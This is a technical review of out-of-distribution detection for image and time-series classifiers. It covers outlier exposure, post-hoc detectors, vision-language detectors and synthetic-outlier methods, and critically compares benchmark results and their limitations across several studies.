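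| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 90.6% / 52.2% | 76.7% / 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ (post-hoc) | 95.9% / 19.6% | 88.1% / 49.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.5% / 13.8% | 81.6% / 61.9% |
| DivOE | 97.8% / 11.7% | 82.0% / 60.1% |
| RecOE | 98.7% / 4.4% | 91.1% / 36.3% |

Mahalanobis++ scales all feature vectors to the same length, then measures how far an input's features lie from those of each known class, allowing for how spread out the features are. It performs worse than ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 but much better on ImageNet. The comparison is nearly the same with DivOE, a variant of outlier exposure that alters the auxiliary outliers to make them more diverse.

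RecOE, Shen and colleagues' own method, drops the uniform target and works with the network's features. Training finds two low-dimensional subspaces that capture the main variations among ordinary images and among auxiliary outliers, respectively. For a new image, the detector projects the features onto each subspace and takes the squared length of the remainder as the error. The score is the error for the outlier subspace minus the error for the ordinary one. If these errors are 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.6, which suggests an ordinary image.

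On ImageNet, RecOE beats Mahalanobis++ on near outliers, with an AUROC of 88.5% against 81.5%, but is slightly behind on far outliers, with 93.6% against 94.8%. It doesn't always beat ordinary outlier exposure either. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers, RecOE missed fewer outliers at the 95% threshold (63.6% against 69.2%) but had a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%).

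The choice of datasets is a reason to read these results cautiously. One of the CIFAR-10 test sets consists of resized scene pictures. Zhang and colleagues exclude pictures of this kind from OpenOOD because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect. For ImageNet, the auxiliary outliers come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of one of OpenOOD's near test sets, so training and test categories can easily overlap.

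The post-hoc detectors on ImageNet also ran on a weak classifier with 68.7% accuracy, while the networks fine-tuned with outlier exposure reached 75.9%. Zhang and colleagues' standard network of the same design reached 76.2%, so the fine-tuning probably restored accuracy that the starting network lacked. ASH, a post-hoc detector, had an AUROC of 77.0% on the weak classifier but 95.7% on far outliers in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The test sets partly differ, but such a large gap suggests that the choice of classifier also matters.

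### Pre-trained vision-language models

Larger pre-trained models offer another way to avoid training on outliers. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with text from a huge collection of captioned images, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names, without further training. In Zhang and colleagues' early tests on ImageNet, CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier at detecting far outliers, but its results on near outliers were mixed.

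Later detectors make better use of the text side of the model. NegLabel compares a picture with the names of the known classes and with many words that don't describe any of them. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists an average AUROC of 94.8% and an FPR95 of 23.8% for NegLabel with a large CLIP model. On test outliers from the same four datasets, ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 81.6% and an FPR95 of 61.9%, and RecOE had 91.1% and 36.3%.

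*Vision Also You Need* (2026) adds a language model that can process images. On a small task with ten ImageNet classes and near outliers, the method's FPR95 was 3.8%, compared with 7.0% for an earlier CLIP-based method. On the full set of ImageNet classes with far outliers, the lead shrank to 0.8 percentage points.

These comparisons favour the pre-trained models in two ways. CLIP is larger than the ResNet-50 classifier in Shen and colleagues' tests, and its training data may have included pictures much like the test outliers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) raise the second objection about pre-trained models in general in *ICONIC-444*. This may not matter to someone who only wants a working detector, as long as the training data also covers the outliers that turn up in use. But the scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect kinds of objects that were not in their training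 data.

Krumpl and colleagues built a benchmark from 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly foods such as grains and nuts, falling through an industrial sorting machine. They tested 22 post-hoc detectors and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even for outliers that look nothing like the known classes. None of the detectors was trained on outliers, so the study doesn't test outlier exposure, but it suggests that post-hoc detectors that score well on ImageNet may not do well on a specialised task.

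### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Outlier exposure usually lowers accuracy slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200. Meinke and Hein found somewhat larger changes in both directions. The error rate rose from 2.9% to 4.1% on house numbers and from 23.3% to 24.7% on CIFAR-100, but fell from 5.6% to 4.7% on CIFAR-10.

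Fine-tuning is quick on small images. Shen and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, so ten epochs took less than two and a half minutes. RecOE took 18% longer. On ImageNet, four epochs of RecOE took nearly five hours. A version that left the network unchanged and trained only the two subspaces took a tenth of the time, and its AUROC of 88.2% matched that of Mahalanobis++.

After training, a detector based on confidence adds almost no work to ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues found that some post-hoc detectors, such as ASH and KNN (which searches for the most similar training examples), could increase the time per image by orders of magnitude. If a system handles many images, avoiding these slower detectors may quite quickly save as much time as the training took.

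### Plant diseases

Benchmark datasets are large and tidy, but classifiers for specialised tasks often have much less data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, published in May 2026, tested several methods on a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). The training set had about 8,500 leaves, and the auxiliary outliers were 1,600 varied photographs. The table gives the AUROC on three kinds of test outlier, followed by the accuracy averaged over the five classes.

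| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Five yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy margin | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Reject class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Outlier exposure clearly improved on plain confidence and did not reduce accuracy. On flowers, however, replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease class achieved most of the improvement without any outliers. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 58% for plain confidence on flowers, which is what 41.5% becomes if the ranking is reversed. If 58% is right, outlier exposure gained 24 points on flowers rather than 41.

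The reject class did best by a wide margin, but the paper leaves it out of the main comparison as an "upper bound" because it uses labelled outliers. That seems too strict, since outlier exposure and the energy method trained on the same 1,600 outliers. The difference in starting points is a better reason for caution. The reject-class network started from general ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier, and this could explain part of the result. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a reject class less effective than ordinary outlier exposure, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found the two about equal, so a result on one plant dataset isn't enough to show that a reject class is generally better.

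The study also found problems that had not appeared on the large benchmarks. With a high learning rate and a heavy weight on the outliers, the classifier became unsure about ordinary leaves as well. Training with outliers from the start, which had worked better on CIFAR-10 than fine-tuning, did not converge reliably on this smaller dataset.

### Time series and street scenes

Outlier exposure did much worse on time series, such as heartbeats, sound recordings and readings from motion sensors. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni tested it on 158 datasets from two archives in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (May 2026). Each dataset served in turn as the in-distribution data, with the others as outliers. Near outliers came from datasets of the same type as the in-distribution data, such as a second set of heartbeats. To keep training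 and test outliers different, they trained on far outliers when they tested on near ones, and the other way round.

FPR95 here is the share of outliers missed. On near outliers, plain confidence missed 67% in the archive of single-channel recordings and 63% in the multichannel archive. After outlier exposure, it missed 73% and 76%, so the training had made detection worse. A simple yes-or-no classifier trained on auxiliary outliers and scored with Mahalanobis++ missed only 13% in each archive.

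Much of this difference comes from the score. Lunardi and colleagues also built a network that learns from auxiliary outliers without the uniform loss. It missed 85% of multichannel near outliers with confidence as the score and 5% with Mahalanobis++. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using confidence on time series than against training on auxiliary outliers. Still, the auxiliary outliers helped this network little. Without them, it missed 6% of the same near outliers and did slightly better on far outliers, missing 3.3% instead of 4.2%.

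Street scenes are harder because a system must find an unfamiliar object among familiar ones. An ordinary object detector may miss the unfamiliar object by treating it as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-generated objects into street photographs and trained a detector to label them as an extra class. Despite its name, the method doesn't use the uniform loss and is closer to training with a reject class.

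On one set of real road obstacles, the share of obstacles found rose from 25% to 85%, but false detections also rose, from 144 to 471. On a second set, with pictures from the web, the share found fell slightly, from 61% to 57%, and false detections fell from 6,772 to 1,222. Mean average precision on familiar objects fell from 42.2% to 40.6%.

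## Why does it miss outliers unlike those it was trained on?

Outlier exposure trains a network to tell its own classes from the auxiliary outliers. The network can do this using any feature that differs between the two groups, even one that doesn't help it recognise other outliers. The loss doesn't correct this, because it depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs.

### An example with two features

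Suppose we train a classifier of cats and dogs with pictures of cars as auxiliary outliers. The animals have fur and a face, and the cars have neither. Suppose also that the other details of any picture, such as ear shape or markings, favour one of the two classes by 3 logits. The network could learn to use these details only when it detects fur, only when it detects a face, or only when it detects both, and to output equal logits otherwise.

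With two classes, a difference of 3 between the logits gives a confidence of exp(3)/[exp(3) + 1], or 95%. Equal logits give 50%, the lowest possible confidence.

| Picture | Fur | Face | Fur network | Face network | Network that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog (training) | yes | yes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Car (auxiliary outlier) | no | no | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Striped fur coat | yes | no | 95% | 50% | 50% |
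| Portrait of a person | no | yes | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Fox | yes | yes | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The three networks have identical training loss and an AUROC of 100% on cars. Yet the fur network is 95% confident about the coat, and the face network is 95% confident about the portrait. All three are wrongly confident about the fox. Its muzzle and tail distinguish it from the animals in the training classes, but a network can separate those animals from cars without learning about either feature.

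Which feature the network learns depends partly on which is easier. Fur is a simple texture, so a network might learn it before it can recognise faces. Once the network gives every car equal probabilities, the gradient of the outlier loss, p(k) − 1/K, is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both logits. The outlier term then stops changing the weights, whether or not the network has learned anything about faces. In real training the gradient never reaches exactly zero, but an easy feature can remove most of the loss early on and leave little gradient for learning a second one.

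Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem with text. They warn that if the auxiliary text isn't prepared first, a network may find "easy-to-learn cues" that reduce the loss in unintended ways and make it a weaker detector. For their character-level language model, they converted the Wikipedia passages to lower case and left out characters that never appeared in the ordinary training text. Otherwise the model could have identified a passage as an outlier from a single unusual character, whatever the passage was about. They report that making the auxiliary text more like the ordinary text significantly improved detection.

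### Training on noise

Noise is an extreme example of a feature that is easy to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used them as auxiliary outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers. This is to be expected, because a noisy picture of a truck still shows a truck, so the noise is the only difference to learn.

Hein and colleagues used images of noise. They shuffled the pixels of training images or chose every pixel at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. These images made up half of each training batch, and a loss much like that of outlier exposure pushed the classifier towards equal probabilities on them. The table shows the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

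| Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New noise images of the same kind | 82.7% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet objects outside the CIFAR-10 classes | 85.8% | 85.3% | 75.7% | 74.9% |

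Training on noise fixed the classifier's failures on noise but did not improve its detection of photographs of objects and rooms. The large gain on house numbers is more surprising. It may come from the blurring, since a small picture of a house number, like blurred noise, is mostly soft patches of colour with little fine detail.

The other classifiers showed a similar pattern. Outlier exposure raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on house numbers from 71.0% to 87.4%, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.8% to 71.1%. A classifier of handwritten digits became much less confident about greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures (from 49% to 10.5%) but hardly less confident about handwritten letters (from 82% to 79%).

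### Size and variety

If a few features are enough to separate a narrow set of outliers from ordinary inputs, a more varied set should force the network to learn more features. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as auxiliary outliers. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, averaged over thresholds. Their tests had one outlier for every five ordinary inputs, so random guessing would score about 17%.

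Training with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, so adding classes beyond thirty barely helped. In the main experiments, the plain CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59.2%, and training with 80 Million Tiny Images raised this to 90.5%. Those experiments included CIFAR-100 among the test outliers, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

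Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training outliers matters as well as their number. The class counts alone don't quite establish this. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so unless the total was held fixed, thirty classes also supplied three times as many images as ten.

Two of their other results are better evidence. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images served as the auxiliary set. But 50,000 far more varied images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger sample they normally used. CIFAR-10 may also be unusually unsuitable for this classifier, because its cars and trucks look much like the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, so the outlier loss and the ordinary loss partly work against each other.

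The source of the training outliers seems to matter less once they are diverse. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, the classifier became better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise. Training on difficult photographs can help a network make finer distinctions between objects, but these photographs contain nothing like the pixel patterns of noise. Simply choosing outliers close to the known classes does not avoid this trade-off, though a better selection might.

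### The dependence on 80 Million Tiny Images

Many of the best results on near outliers came from using 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary set, which suited the test unusually well. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from it, so its pictures match theirs in size, origin and style. A network therefore can't separate the two groups by style and has to learn something about what the pictures show.

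After the collection's creators withdrew it, Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages, whose photographs they shrank to the size of CIFAR pictures. They also published results with the old collection so that others could compare. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary training and for outlier exposure with each auxiliary set.

| Classifier | Test outliers | Ordinary training | With Tiny Images | With OpenImages |
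|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.8% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 93.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.9% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 76.4% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier's gain on near outliers shrank from about six points to one, and the CIFAR-100 classifier's gain on them disappeared. Gains on far outliers mostly remained. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OpenImages missed none of the classrooms but missed 52% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 56% after ordinary training.

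Two further tests show how narrow the learned distinction was. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC rose from 75.5% to 99.6% on new pictures from OpenImages, but only from 79.7% to 80.2% on pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Both are broad collections of everyday photographs, so a network that had learned to recognise anything outside its hundred classes should have improved substantially on both.

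The classifier may have learned to detect traces of the shrinking instead. This would also explain the perfect scores on classroom pictures, which Meinke and colleagues also shrank from larger photographs. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. OpenImages photographs might also differ from CIFAR pictures in composition, for example by more often showing whole scenes rather than single objects.

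Whatever the cause, the older results on near outliers are a poor guide to how well outlier exposure will work elsewhere, because those tests used an auxiliary set that closely matched the training pictures. Someone building a classifier for medical scans or machine parts will rarely have such a set.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the choice of auxiliary outliers. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from the training distribution, they say, but confidence only compares the known classes with each other. They see the same problem in a network's features, which are learned because they help separate the known classes. In their view, outlier exposure doesn't remove this mismatch. The network can still only choose among the known classes, and the features that separate those classes from one set of outliers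 often fail on another.

A small experiment supports the point about features. A network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs were almost the same as for cats, because training had never required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on the distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used a larger network trained on ImageNet. They kept only the 32 directions in its feature space along which ImageNet pictures and one set of outliers, ImageNet-OOD, varied most. This made the distance-based detector better at detecting those outliers but worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. The useful directions depended on which outliers they wanted to detect.

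Neither network had trained on outliers, so these experiments show what an ordinary classifier lacks. Outlier training might supply it, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the study of apple leaves, offers some evidence that it can. Before outlier training, the distance to the most similar training leaves in feature space separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 81%, compared with 58% for confidence. The features already contained information that the confidence score did not reflect. After training with the energy margin, the AUROC of the distance measure rose to 98%, so the features had improved too.

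The criticism that outlier exposure answers the wrong question also seems only partly right. An ideal network's confidence rises with the probability that an input is ordinary rather than one of the auxiliary outliers. This is close to the measure Li and colleagues want, but the confidence also depends on how clearly the input belongs to one class, and it accounts for only one kind of outlier.

The second limitation is hard to avoid. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an outlier are proportional to

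p(x | outlier) / p(x | ordinary)

The numerator depends on which outliers the system will meet. Li and colleagues use essentially this ratio to argue that modeling ordinary inputs alone isn't enough. But the ratio applies to every detector, and an auxiliary set at least provides a guess at the numerator. So their objection amounts to saying that the guess will often be bad.

The first limitation also matters because many ordinary pictures are ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested standard classifiers on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. The classifiers were so unsure about these that their confidence barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of around 60%. Pushing predictions on true outliers towards equal probabilities doesn't make such photographs less ambiguous.

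Giving the classifier a separate "none of these" class keeps it from confusing unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones, but it still depends on the auxiliary set. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice. Bottles resemble cups, but a hamster is more like a porcupine than like any example of "none of these" the network was trained on.

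But two kinds of outlier are very few to learn from. The reject class that did almost perfectly in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* was trained on 1,600 varied photographs, though its different starting weights may also have helped. The failure on hamsters is therefore stronger evidence against using a tiny auxiliary set than against extra classes in general.

### Transfer to emojis and letters

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure directly by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from 597 ImageNet categories as auxiliary outliers. Detection improved on most of the six test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They suspect that the digits were too different from the natural photographs used in training.

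Hendrycks and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar tests. Their house-number classifier trained with ordinary web photographs as outliers, yet it became better at detecting emojis and street photographs of letters. False alarms on house numbers fell from 11.4% to 0.3% at the threshold that caught 95% of the emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% at the threshold that caught 95% of the letters. Their scene classifier, which trained with ImageNet photographs as outliers, improved even more on emojis. Its AUROC rose from 82.7% to 99.9%.

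So the auxiliary outliers needn't look like the test outliers. The letters test this especially well because they resemble digits far more than they resemble the web photographs. Still, the house-number classifier was already good at detecting both kinds before outlier exposure, with AUROCs of 96.4% and 97.9%. House numbers also look so much alike that a network may be able to learn what they have in common and treat everything else as an outlier. The classes of CIFAR-10 range from frogs to ships, so they have much less in common for a network to learn.

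In the same experiments, the classifier for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet also trained with ImageNet photographs as outliers. Its AUROC rose from 72.8% to 97.9% on photographs of new ImageNet categories, but only from 62.0% to 65.1% on noise in which every colour value is randomly one of two extremes. Scoring by confidence may be part of the problem, since scoring by the outlier loss worked much better on another kind of noise. However, the CIFAR-10 classifier, also scored by confidence, improved from 79.9% to 99.8% on the same two-valued noise.

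How similar images look to people is an unreliable guide to how well a detector will tell them apart. Emojis and this noise both look nothing like photographs, so it would have been hard to predict that outlier exposure would help a lot with one and very little with the other. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, most methods found cars about as hard to tell from apple leaves as flowers. After outlier exposure, the FPR95 was 28% on textures, 55% on cars and 85% on flowers.

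Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish similarity in how pictures look from similarity in the kind of thing they show. They define near outliers as inputs that look like the training data but belong to a different class. They also point out that the usual labels "near" and "far" aren't based on a measure of distance that is independent of a particular model. Without such a measure, saying that a detector works on outliers "similar to" its auxiliary set mostly describes past results and doesn't tell us which new outliers it will catch.

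### Familiar objects in a new style

Learning the wrong difference can also make a classifier worse at its main job. Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without outlier exposure on three other sets of pictures of the same classes. STL-10 and CINIC-10 include pictures from other sources, while CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 pictures altered in 15 ways, such as blurring, fog and added noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these tests. Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, though Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of only half a point in a very similar experiment.

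An ideal network would keep its accuracy on pictures similar to its ordinary training pictures, but a picture in a new style may be too different from them. If the network gives that picture nearly equal logits, as it was trained to do for outliers, small errors can decide the label.

The choice of auxiliary set may have made the loss worse. STL-10 and CINIC-10 both contain pictures from ImageNet, which was also the source of the auxiliary outliers. If the network had learned to treat the look of shrunken ImageNet photographs as a sign of an outlier, it would also be unsure about an ImageNet picture of a truck. This can't be the whole explanation, because the altered pictures in CIFAR-10-C come from CIFAR-10. For these, Li and colleagues' explanation is more plausible: training a network to be unsure about a large and varied set of inputs also makes it worse at recognising familiar objects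 that look slightly different.

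## Can better-chosen or synthetic outliers close the gap?

Outlier exposure controls a network's output only on the auxiliary outliers, so an obvious remedy is to supply better ones. Researchers have tried picking the most useful pictures from a large collection, blending them with training images, altering them, and making new outliers from scratch. A few have also proved theorems about outliers the network never saw. Below, FPR95 is the share of outliers missed.

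### Selecting informative outliers

Most pictures in a large collection look nothing like the training classes, so they soon contribute almost no gradient. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) therefore trains only on outliers that are hard to tell from images of those classes.

Their network has an extra output, f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of the input's features. A large positive f means "outlier", a large negative f means "ordinary", and zero means a 50% probability of each. The weights w are uncertain, so the program keeps a probability distribution over them. Each epoch has five steps:

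1. Draw one set of weights w from the distribution.
2. Compute f for 400,000 candidate outliers.
3. Keep the 50,000 candidates whose f is closest to zero.
4. Train the network for one epoch on these and the ordinary images, using the energy loss.
5. Update the distribution over w with the new features.

Suppose three candidates have the features (3, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 2). If the program draws w = (1.5, −1), their values of f are 4.5, 0.7 and −2, so it picks the second candidate, whose value is closest to zero. If it draws w = (1.2, 0.2) in the next epoch, the values are 3.6, 1.36 and 0.4, so it picks the third. If the program always used its best estimate of w, it could keep choosing the same kind of outlier. Drawing w at random, a technique called Thompson sampling, makes it try others.

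On a CIFAR-100 classifier, POEM lowered the average FPR95 from 19.3% with randomly chosen outliers to 15.1%. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered it only to 19.2%, so the choice of outliers mattered more than their number. Training with POEM took about ten hours instead of five. The auxiliary outliers were ImageNet pictures, while the tests used house numbers, textures and scenes. The benefit therefore extended to pictures unlike the selected ones, but all the test pictures were far outliers.

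Ming and colleagues also prove that outliers near the boundary improve a bound on the error rate in a simple model with two bell-shaped clusters, one of ordinary data and one of auxiliary outliers. The theorem is therefore about learning to detect the auxiliary distribution from fewer examples, and doesn't cover any other kind of outlier.

### Mixing outliers with training images

Selection cannot supply anything that the collection lacks. A classifier of bird species needs to reject unfamiliar birds, but a general collection may contain few pictures that come close to them. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, fill the space in between by blending each outlier with a training image:

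mixed picture = s × training image + (1 − s) × outlier

target for class k = s × y(k) + (1 − s)/K

Here y(k) is 1 for the training image's class and 0 for the others, and s is a random number between 0 and 1. With s = 0.7, a colour value of 200 in a picture of a cat and one of 100 in a picture of a bicycle combine to give 170. In a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, the target probabilities for the combined picture are 0.8 for cat and 0.1 each for dog and horse. Another version pastes part of one picture into the other.

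The target has the same form as the ideal output under outlier exposure, w q(k) + (1 − w)/K. In that ideal output, w is undefined wherever neither ordinary inputs nor outliers occur. Mixing puts training examples in some of those places and assigns w a value there.

The tests used separate classifiers for aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Near outliers were classes left out of training, such as unfamiliar birds for the bird classifier. Far outliers came from the other three datasets. The auxiliary outliers were web photographs, from which Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues had removed 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects. The table gives FPR95 on near outliers, then on far outliers, averaged over three choices of which classes to leave out. The last column shows results for the cut-and-paste version.

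| Classifier | Plain confidence | Outlier exposure | Mixed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 79% / 29% | 80% / 1% | 71% / 1% |
| Cars | 44% / 13% | 48% / 0% | 31% / 0% |
| Butterflies | 67% / 12% | 69% / 7% | 60% / 6% |
| Birds | 78% / 31% | 79% / 2% | 73% / 8% |

Ordinary outlier exposure nearly eliminated misses on most of the far outliers but slightly worsened detection of near outliers. Mixing improved detection of near outliers for all four classifiers and raised accuracy by about one point. The bird classifier still missed nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar birds.

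In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the mixed images covered the region where the unfamiliar test classes lay, even though a new type of aircraft looks nothing like a familiar one with a patch of something else pasted over it. Some of the benefit came from mixing itself, since blending training images only with one another also improved detection of near outliers, though by less.

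### Altering the outliers or the network

In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues alter collected outliers to make the network more confident on them. Their method, DivOE, leaves part of each batch of outliers unchanged. In the rest, it repeatedly moves each colour value by a fixed step in the direction that would raise the outlier loss, keeping the value within a set limit of where it started. With a step of 0.02 and a limit of 0.05, a value of 0.50 could go to 0.52, then 0.54, then 0.55. The network then trains to be unsure about both the unchanged and the altered outliers.

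With Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set, DivOE lowered a CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 from 27.7% to 24.8%. The test outliers were textures and scenes. DivOE's altered outliers still showed the same objects under faint noise, so they were hardly more like the test pictures than the originals were. Perhaps the training helped by making the network's output change less abruptly around outliers in general. Altering the entire batch could make detection worse, and the benefit disappeared when the limit on the alterations was very large.

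*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOE, a method that changes the network's weights instead of the pictures. For a single multiplication, the two are equivalent. If a weight is 2 and its input is 3, raising either by 10% gives 6.6, since 2.2 × 3 = 2 × 3.3. DOE looks for a small change to all the weights that makes the network do especially badly on the auxiliary outliers, then trains the network to be unsure about those outliers even after the change.

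The worst regret measures how badly a network can do on unfamiliar inputs. For one out-distribution, the regret is the network's outlier loss minus the lowest loss that any network of the same kind could reach. The worst regret is the largest regret over all possible out-distributions. It would be the right quantity to minimise, but the program can search only the out-distributions it can make by combining small weight changes with the auxiliary outliers, and it estimates the regret from the size of a gradient.

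One theorem shows that changing the weights amounts to changing the input distribution, but it requires every layer's weight matrix to be invertible, which rules out any layer that reduces the number of features. Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the new distribution differs from the old one, not that it is closer to the outliers that will turn up in use.

Wang, Ye and colleagues report that DOE lowered FPR95 by 7.3 points on CIFAR-10, 20.3 on CIFAR-100 and 14.0 on ImageNet, compared with ordinary outlier exposure. The method never produces the altered pictures it implies, so nobody can check by eye whether the test outliers resembled them.

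### Making outliers from the training data

Other methods need no collection of outliers. VOS, from 2022, fits a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draws artificial outliers from its sparse outer parts. NPOS, from 2023, also looks for unlikely features but does not assume that each class follows a Gaussian. Dream-OOD makes pictures rather than features, by slightly changing the numerical description of a class name and passing the result to an image generator.

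*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), published in 2026, objects that real clusters of features are often stretched or otherwise irregular. GCOS sets aside the directions in which a class's features vary most, which together account for up to 90% of the total variance. It then starts at the class average and moves along one of the remaining directions, in which ordinary examples hardly differ.

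GCOS decides how far from the average to place its outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread in each direction. Suppose the features have a variance of 0.01 in the chosen direction. A point at distance a from the average then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of a²/0.01. If this value is below 6 for 95% of held-out ordinary examples and below 9.2 for 99%, GCOS places its outliers where the value is between 6 and 9.2, which means a is between 0.24 and 0.30. In a direction with a variance of 1, a point 0.30 from the average would be ordinary.

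The tests used digits in new colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial products and retinal scans showing other eye diseases. The table gives the AUROC. NCIS is a more flexible successor to Dream-OOD.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Products | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
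| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

A digit in a new colour still belongs to its old class, so a network scores higher in the first column by rejecting a mere change in style. Without that column, VOS and Dream-OOD average 83.4% and 82.3%, slightly below the 84.3% for training with no outliers. GCOS averages 91.5% and NCIS 90.4%. Some of the tests also seem small. All five methods in the table have false positive rates on the industrial products that are multiples of 1/65, so one group probably contained only 65 images.

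These near outliers may well have resembled the artificial ones in feature space, since GCOS places its points just outside each class. But the method depends on features that separate outliers from the known classes. Li and colleagues' network, which had learned cats but not dogs, gave both animals almost the same features. If a dog lands in the middle of the cat cluster, a tighter boundary around the cluster won't exclude it. Wang, Ye and colleagues also object that outliers made in feature space may do little to improve the layers that compute the features.

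### Do the improvements hold up?

Two groups re-ran several of these methods while testing their own. Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set, while *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used 80 Million Tiny Images. The table shows how each method changed a CIFAR-100 classifier's average FPR95 on far outliers, compared with the simpler method it builds on.

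| Method | Simpler method | Zhu and colleagues | Wang, Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| POEM | Energy loss, random outliers | 27.9% → 26.5% | 36.3% → 34.8% |
| MixOE (mixed outliers) | Outlier exposure | 27.7% → 35.3% | not tested |
| DOE | Outlier exposure | 27.7% → 30.7% | 43.1% → 41.0% |
| VOS | Energy score, no outliers | 71.9% → 70.9% | 69.8% → 73.8% |

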